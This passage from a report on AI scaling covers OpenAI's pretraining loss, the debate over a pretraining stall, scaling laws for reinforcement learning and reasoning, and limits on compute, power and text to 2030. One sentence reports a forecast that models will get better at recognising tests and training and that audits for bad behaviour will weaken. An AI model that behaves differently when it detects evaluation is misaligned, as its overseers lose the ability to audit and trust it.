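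The choice of text is harder to fix. Pachocki reported loss on code because OpenAI relies on that number most. He concedes that it would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. The later models could have a milder version of this problem. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data in 2026, or found better code, the loss on its codebase would fall faster than the loss on other writing. Lourie, Hu and Cho observed this effect in much smaller models. Losses on general text for the same 13 models would show how much of the acceleration is specific to programming.

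Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but says it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the shape. Even with only 10,000 test tokens, and a penalty that typically varied by about 2 from one token to the next, the random error in the average would be around 0.02, compared with a fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematics model. Tokens from the same file are related, so the true error would be larger, but much of it cancels when models are compared on the same text.

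A systematic error is more plausible. For instance, newer models may have trained on code that resembles the test set, which would matter more because the set is small. Microsoft's result is somewhat reassuring, because a model from another company reached a low loss on the same text. But it is a single data point, so it can't confirm when OpenAI's curve bent. Sharing the test set also creates a new risk, because each company with a copy has to keep it out of its training data.

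Researchers at Google DeepMind raised a different objection, that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. For example, a model gets a lower loss when it anticipates a common bug in a program.

### Had pretraining stalled?

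The argument over whether progress had stalled began in late 2024, long before any of these figures were public. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described the pattern that made people suspicious, in which companies kept releasing smaller models that matched or beat their old flagships but did not release new flagships. Google had released no large successor to Gemini 1.0 Ultra in over a year. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, then removed the date from its website.

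Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Claude 3.5 Opus was late. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Fast Company described new training data as scarce and further increases in compute as very expensive. It also reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder closely associated with scaling, now thought that making everything bigger brought smaller returns than before. He later spoke of a return to an "age of research", in which progress would depend more on new ideas.

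SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gave a different account of the missing flagship models. It claimed that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as its size implied, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and evaluate its answers. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. If Sonnet can be trained to do most of what Opus can, Anthropic has little reason to sell Opus. SemiAnalysis also hinted that OpenAI was using Orion in the same way. But outsiders could not check either SemiAnalysis's claim about how well Opus had scaled or the reports it dismissed.

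OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and the loss data help explain its lukewarm reception. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text than other models of the time, and OpenAI's ordinary releases caught up with it only in 2026. The large run had therefore worked, at least by the measure that pretraining aims to improve. But users were comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which were better at the problems where people most noticed progress, so it disappointed people who had expected another advance like GPT-4.

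Much of the debate mixed up these two kinds of failure. In the first, loss is higher than the scaling laws predicted. Nothing that OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic has published shows this, but we can't rule it out without knowing the training compute. In the second, loss falls as predicted, but the gains are too small to justify the expense. GPT-4.5 fits the second kind fairly well for a buyer in early 2025, when reasoning training offered larger gains for the money.

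The sceptics were therefore right about what drove OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar account in a passage quoted in the Oxford essay, describing pretraining as the main thing being scaled from 2020 to 2023, with reinforcement learning on chains of thought added in 2024. The essay accused developers of having "downplayed the ending" of pretraining's remarkable era, but that ending proved temporary, as loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Raschka takes the series, which comes from inside a closed laboratory, as support for the view that pretraining has not plateaued.

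The evidence fits Sutskever's position better than the simple claim of a stall. OpenAI credits both research and compute for the 2026 acceleration, and Pachocki adds that AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The loss curve would look the same whether new methods or larger runs caused most of the acceleration. The first would mean that research revived pretraining, much as Sutskever would have expected, while the second would mean that the believers in scale were right and developers had only been short of chips or money.

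Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a longtime critic of language models, accepts that the models keep improving at what they do. But he denies that training on text leads to human-level intelligence, because people and animals learn most of what they know from the physical world. No loss curve could settle this objection. The mathematics results are evidence against the view that language models would hit a low ceiling in abstract reasoning. But neither those results nor a lower loss on OpenAI's code has much bearing on whether such a model understands what happens when someone tips over a glass.

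### Do abilities arrive at particular losses?

OpenAI's models did have the losses and abilities that Pachocki pairs, but he paired them afterwards and concedes that nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes that not "one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this.

Labels attached afterwards are weak evidence, because almost any steadily changing quantity could be labelled the same way. Release dates also line up with OpenAI's milestones, but they don't cause mathematical ability. Mowshowitz raises this objection about the jump in mathematics. Everything about the models was improving at once, so lower loss was bound to correlate with new abilities whether or not one produced the other.

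The mathematics case is nevertheless Pachocki's best evidence. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. This before-and-after comparison on the same kind of question shows that the change was sudden, but not that the loss caused it, since the new model may also have had different post-training or more time to think.

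All-or-nothing scoring may partly explain the suddenness, as with the addition problems that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo studied. A model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 95 percent of the time completes the proof 0.6 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it 37 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore look like the crossing of a threshold at 0.76, even if something other than pretraining caused the gain.

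The strict version of the claim, that a given loss brings a given ability, already looks doubtful, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses and very different abilities. A weaker version, closer to what Pachocki argues, is that the loss limits what later training can draw out. This is harder to refute, because he can reply that any missing ability hasn't been drawn out yet. OpenAI could test it by giving an old base model such as GPT-4.5 its newest post-training. If the result matched GPT-5.5, the base model's loss would look like a good guide to its potential. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base offers another test, since it should be able to match GPT-5.6 Sol after comparable post-training if the weaker version is right.

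The claim is even more flexible because the irreducible loss of the test text is unknown. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. Suppose loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69 with OpenAI's next model. That would remove 9 percent of the reducible loss if the floor were zero, but 44 percent if it were 0.6. Someone who believes that loss tracks intelligence can therefore read a fast fall as a sign of coming abilities and a slow one as a sign that each step now matters more.

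His forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 would be easy to satisfy, since he doesn't name the transformative abilities he expects and people will surely find something new to point to. He also expects the main current methods of auditing models for bad behaviour to work less well in that range, and he expects models to become better at recognising when they are in a test or in training. These two predictions would be easier to prove wrong, because researchers can measure both before and after OpenAI reaches those losses. He also thinks models could conceivably produce a run of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one he saw in mathematics.

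## Scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning time

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while its products improved greatly, so a forecaster also needs to know how capabilities improve with compute used after pretraining. Developers use this compute for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and for inference, when the finished model answers questions. Inference compute grows when the model reasons for longer or tries the same question many times.

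### More thinking and more attempts

Much of the discussion started with two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. They show o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, with one chart plotting it against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for thinking during the exam. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the results in both charts lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute the gains required.

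With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 exam, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

Simple probability explains why repeated attempts can help so much. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

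1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to three problems of different difficulty. The last column gives the average, which would be the score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each.

| Attempts | p = 20% | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% | 70% |
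| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

Success on the 1 percent problem goes from unlikely to almost certain between 10 and 1,000 attempts. The average rises more gradually, by 15 to 26 points per tenfold increase in attempts, because harder problems become solvable once the easier ones are solved. A benchmark whose problems vary widely in difficulty can therefore show steady progress for a long time.

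*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. One of its tests was SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software and the software's own tests check the fix. The coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Repeated attempts with a cheaper model could also solve more problems for less money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for a total of $10.80, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

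The formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b fitted to the data, described coverage c well on most tasks, but it fit some curves poorly, such as one for formal proofs. More attempts do not help when the chance of success is effectively zero. All eight Pythia models failed every competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

### Recognising the right answer

Generating many answers is useful only if the user can tell which one is right. Software tests can check a program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. For an ordinary maths problem without an answer key, developers usually take a majority vote or train a second model to score the answers. Brown and colleagues tried both on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but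 the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent accuracy. When a model's most common answer is wrong, extra attempts only make that answer more certain to win the vote.

OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much a system's score can depend on selecting among its candidate answers. The company entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, so the system generated many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could write programs good enough for gold, but the system could not reliably identify them.

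The benefit of more attempts therefore depends on how easily someone can check the work. This seriously limits forecasts about jobs, since nobody has a quick test for whether a legal strategy or a research plan is good.

### Trading model size for reasoning

Developers with more compute can train a larger model or let a smaller one use more compute when answering. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two on the MATH benchmark with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained it to revise its own answers, and trained another model to judge each step of a solution. Revision worked best on easier problems, where the first attempt usually took roughly the right approach. A mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better on harder problems. Choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best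 of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

They then set the small model against one with about 14 times the parameters that answered without extra thinking. A larger model costs more to train and more to run, so how much extra thinking the small model can afford depends on how heavily people will use it. If R is the number of tokens a model will generate in use divided by the number it was pretrained on, a small model can match the total cost of one M times larger by multiplying its inference compute by

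M + 3(M − 1)/R

The formula contains a 3 because training a model takes three times as many operations per token as using it. For M = 14, the formula gives a factor of about 258 for a lightly used model (R = 0.16), 63 for moderate use (R = 0.79) and 16 for heavy use (R = 22).

On easy and medium questions, the small model with extra thinking often beat the larger one. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped very little and the larger model was better. Heavy use also favoured the larger model, except on easy questions. How much inference compute can substitute for pretraining compute therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions and how heavily the model is used. The comparison also understates the small model's compute, because it leaves out the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty.

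*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even more lopsided result, in which a 1-billion-parameter model with enough inference compute beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of MATH problems. A forecaster who ranked the two models by size would have been wrong, at least on this kind of question.

### What reinforcement learning can learn from

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and a program awards 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training program then subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each reward. If four attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so each correct attempt counts as 1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

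If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem only once in a thousand tries will fail all 16 attempts 98 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works mostly on problems the model can already sometimes solve, so its results depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do or only makes it more reliable. The researchers trained two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 maths problems and compared them with the originals. Most often, the trained model did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. It had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but had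 lost some of its rare successes. But on a puzzle that the original Qwen model seldom solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. The more common pattern fits Pachocki's view that later training mostly draws out what pretraining built. It is less clear whether the puzzle result does, because making a rare strategy more common can look just like learning a new one.

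### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also made one of the largest public attempts to find a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve maths problems. They measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

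R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate, R₀ is the pass rate at the start of training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs.

Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, with C_mid at about 10,900 GPU-hours and B at 1.70.

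This forecast was fairly easy. It extrapolated by a factor of only 2, compared with about 10,000 for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. With those constants, the model had made 93 percent of its eventual gain by the halfway point and would have made 98 percent by the end. The second half of the run could therefore add at most 3 percentage points, so predicting no change would have been nearly right. A second test, on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, was a little harder. It extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the curve allows a gain of up to 6 points over that range.

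The choice of formula made a bigger difference. A power law fitted to the first half of the large run, without its earliest stage, implied a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out more of the early data lowered that ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 both times.

Pretraining approaches its limit, the irreducible loss, far more slowly than reinforcement learning approaches its ceiling. In the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes 29 percent of the reducible loss. Near the top of the reinforcement learning curve, the same increase shrinks the remaining gap to about a fiftieth of its size. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two formulas measure different things. But a single reinforcement learning run can reach almost the best performance its setup allows, and no pretraining run has come nearly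 as close to its limit.

The ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe. Scout had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the compute. Allowing longer reasoning raised the smaller model's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. In an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Developers can therefore keep gaining from reinforcement learning if they keep improving the setup, but they can't use the curve to predict how often they will find such improvements.

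It is also uncertain whether the S-shape is right for every run. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis to the early part of two runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming flattened out as the S-shaped curve predicted. This difference could not have been predicted from the early data. The forecasts were reliable on maths benchmarks but much less so on coding and planning. This matters because Khatri and colleagues had tested their curves mainly on problems of the same kind as the training set.

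### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently and that much of its benefit comes from letting models reason for longer. His main evidence is the pair of o1 charts, each of which he estimates covers a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. He takes the slope for reinforcement learning to be half the slope for thinking, so matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would require 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

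A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with this estimate. Accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. But the 10,000-fold figure is rough, since extending the o1 line from its values of 33 and 66 percent, without rounding its slope to a half, gives about 4,000-fold.

The poor returns from reinforcement learning are plausibly due to sparse feedback. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

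Developers could do this because they started with very little reinforcement learning compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. The table shows how the compute needed for further tenfold increases changes as that share grows.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
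|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Judging from a chart by xAI, Ord thought that Grok 4 had reached the point where reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training by July 2025, and that other leading developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

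That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to keep improving. Ord had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning supplied most of the recent gains. In his example of a model's first move to reasoning, the chains of thought became about 30 times longer. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, but it pays for the longer reasoning each time someone asks a question.

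### Whether the cost of reasoning will last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

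The reply also questions the 10,000-fold estimate, because Ord had to read it from a few points on a chart with unlabelled axes. Better algorithms can also change how fast performance improves with compute. Epoch AI notes that in one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the best training recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one.

Epoch AI and Ord can both be right about costs, because Epoch AI's figures show that last year's best performance becomes cheap, while Ord is concerned with what the next advance costs when it first appears. If developers needed ten times more inference compute each year to stay at the frontier and prices fell tenfold, the newest capability would cost the same each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell very quickly, but that much of the progress on advanced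 benchmarks depended on more expensive models. Epoch AI has also warned that a shortage of computing capacity may push up the price of frontier models even while efficiency improves.

Bills may also be rising for the less worrying reason that models now take on larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that these tasks need more compute for the same reason that they take a person more hours. Another Redwood Research post estimates costs for tasks at a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. By this estimate, the model costs roughly 3 percent of what a person would, and this share has not risen as models have improved. If that is right, Ord's worry about running costs is much weaker. But someone still has to check which half of the work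 is good, and that can cost far more than running the model.

Another of Ord's premises, that growth in pretraining had stalled, has held up less well. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly again in 2026, so longer reasoning is not the only remaining way to turn compute into capability. This also makes his claims about reinforcement learning harder to test, because when a model improves after more pretraining and more reinforcement learning, researchers can't tell from the improvement alone which was responsible.

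### Forecasting with three inputs

Before reasoning models, forecasters could treat pretraining compute as the main input. They now need separate assumptions about pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, which interact. Pretraining determines which problems a model can learn from during reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning determines how much the model gains from thinking longer. Khatri and colleagues left a scaling law combining all three to future work. Cheng and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that begin to address parts of this problem. One examines model size, data and compute in maths training, and the other examines how pretraining changes the gains from reinforcement learning.

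Even past scores are harder to interpret when the amount of inference compute varies. An AIME trend could list o1 at 74, 83 or 93 percent, depending on the number of attempts per problem. If the trend uses single attempts one year and 1,000 attempts the next, it reflects added compute as well as progress, so a forecaster has to hold inference compute fixed or at least record it.

The scaling laws for reinforcement learning and reasoning time also have a much weaker record. Public tests have extrapolated reinforcement learning curves by a factor of 2 or 3. For repeated sampling, Brown and colleagues report how closely a formula fits curves they had already measured. This evidence is too limited to support a forecast several years ahead.

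The speed of the first scale-up can also mislead forecasters. Suppose a developer increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold every six months, starting at 1 percent of pretraining compute. It reaches 100 percent after a year, while total training compute has only doubled. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow little faster than the whole budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, the next tenfold increase takes about 17 months instead of six. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, progress from this source would slow to roughly a third of its earlier pace, even with an unchanged scaling law. A line fitted to the first year would miss this slowdown. Some of the faster trends since 2024 may include a one-time gain of this kind, but forecasters can't tell how much from dates and scores alone. Better algorithms or new kinds of training problems could make up for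 the slowdown, but a forecast that assumes they will depends on research results that can't be predicted from compute trends.

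## How long compute, data and algorithms can keep improving

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent range, four- to sixfold), and the largest runs are now roughly 10,000 times bigger than they were then. A forecast for 2030 depends heavily on whether developers can keep finding the money, chips, electricity and text to sustain this growth, and on how far better algorithms can make up for a shortage.

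### What the fivefold growth consists of

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. The cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. Together these multiply the compute used in a frontier run by about 5.2 each year. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a developer that pays $1 billion for a run today would pay $150 billion for one four years from now.

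The supply of AI chips could limit the growth of training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute has grown faster than this, partly because training runs became longer by a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year probably came mainly from developers giving their largest runs a bigger share of the world's chips. This breakdown is rough because the figures cover different years.

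Neither of those extra sources can last. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their share could therefore grow at most three- to fivefold, which would take about four years at 1.4-fold a year. After that, their compute could grow no faster than world production.

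World production depends on spending too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2023, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Multiplying that growth of about 1.7-fold a year by the 1.49-fold gain in computing power per dollar gives almost exactly the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. To sustain that growth until 2030, the four companies would have to spend about $6 trillion that year, around a fifth of what the US economy now produces. If their spending levelled off, growth would come only from better chips and would slow to about 1.5-fold a year.

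*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so scaling comparable to the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Using Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year, that slowdown would reduce growth to 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year.

Spending at the leading companies hasn't slowed yet. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the rate chips have been improving, this growth in spending buys 4.5 to 6 times as much computing power each year.

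The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but some of the early growth was a one-time gain. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that when ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI chips. Similarly, Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand because demand from data centres had grown so much. Once manufacturers have redirected their existing capacity, they must build more.

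### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI ran into the chip shortage while developing GPT-5 in 2025. Josh You estimated in the publication Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. By one estimate, answering users' questions took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute. That would have left the equivalent of 280,000 GPUs for everything else, and at most 80,000 for experiments during such a training run. Josh You called tying up so many chips "pretty irresponsible".

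Reasoning training was also more attractive. You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and reasoning training promised comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer, so it chose a model with less pretraining and more reasoning instead of waiting another year for more chips.

A forecaster can't calculate how many training runs a company can do by dividing its chips by the number each run needs, because the company also uses those chips to serve customers and test new methods. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so competition for chips has probably worsened.

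### Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how large a training run could become. Epoch examined whether compute could keep growing fourfold a year, the rate it estimated at the time, and calculated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
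|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at linked sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Each training step takes a minimum time, called latency, no matter how many chips share the work, because the layers of a network have to run one after another. Developers can process more text per step, but the benefit shrinks beyond a certain batch size.

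The study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. It projected that power would be the first obstacle, followed by chips. The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including its share of cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, so all 16,000 need up to 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the study projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

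To see whether a company could get that much, the study projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 gigawatts of the total available for AI. It then assumed that the largest company would control a third of that AI capacity and use 80 percent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

The weakest assumption is that 80 percent of capacity would go to training. Epoch AI later found that AI's power demand divides roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If the largest company could spare only a third of its capacity for training, it would have 3.3 gigawatts, enough for a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is half the forecast, a small difference on this scale, but the same competition for chips held back GPT-5.

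So far, growth has matched the study's assumption. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute of GPT-4, which came out a little over two years earlier, so compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of about threefold a year from there. But developers disclose so little that the largest run may be much larger than the largest known one.

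Data centres have grown faster than expected. The study described sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts as likely by 2030, and Epoch AI reports that the largest are already approaching 1 gigawatt, about what a million US homes use. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but growth may be slower over the next few years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be 2.5 times the present record after 14 months, compared with four times on the earlier trend.

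Chip output looks less worrying. The study's central estimate was that companies could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If its shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, they would pass 300 million a year in 2030. But those chips would go to many companies and uses, and the calculation assumes that the spending continues.

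Electricity is harder to judge. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is growth of 14 percent a year, close to the 15 percent the study assumed for US capacity. But the study estimated what utilities could supply, and local people may not want the buildings. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, but that would add to the roughly two years a gigawatt site already takes.

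Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still described continued growth as feasible. It listed loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Loss of investor confidence seems the most serious, since the 2024 study deliberately left open whether companies would want to pay for that growth.

### How much text is left

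Spending more money doesn't increase the stock of existing human writing. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated that the public stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for some repetition in training. They projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 gives the same dates, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

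The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter helps to explain these dates. At that ratio, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters and needs about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount around the start of 2028. A model over-trained at 400 tokens per parameter, the recent average for open models, would use all 300 trillion tokens at about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which compute would reach much sooner.

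A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the central estimate of the stock of text. Epoch AI's 2024 study still found such a run feasible because it also counted images, audio and video, which Epoch estimated might triple the available data.

Developers can also use the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models and found that up to four passes through the data were almost as good as new text. Their formula for the value of repetition is

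D′ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text. R*, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, was estimated at about 15.4. Four passes are then as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, 16 passes are equivalent to 10.6 times as much, and unlimited repetition to at most 16.4 times. Repetition therefore delays the shortage by a few years at most, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes part of this gain.

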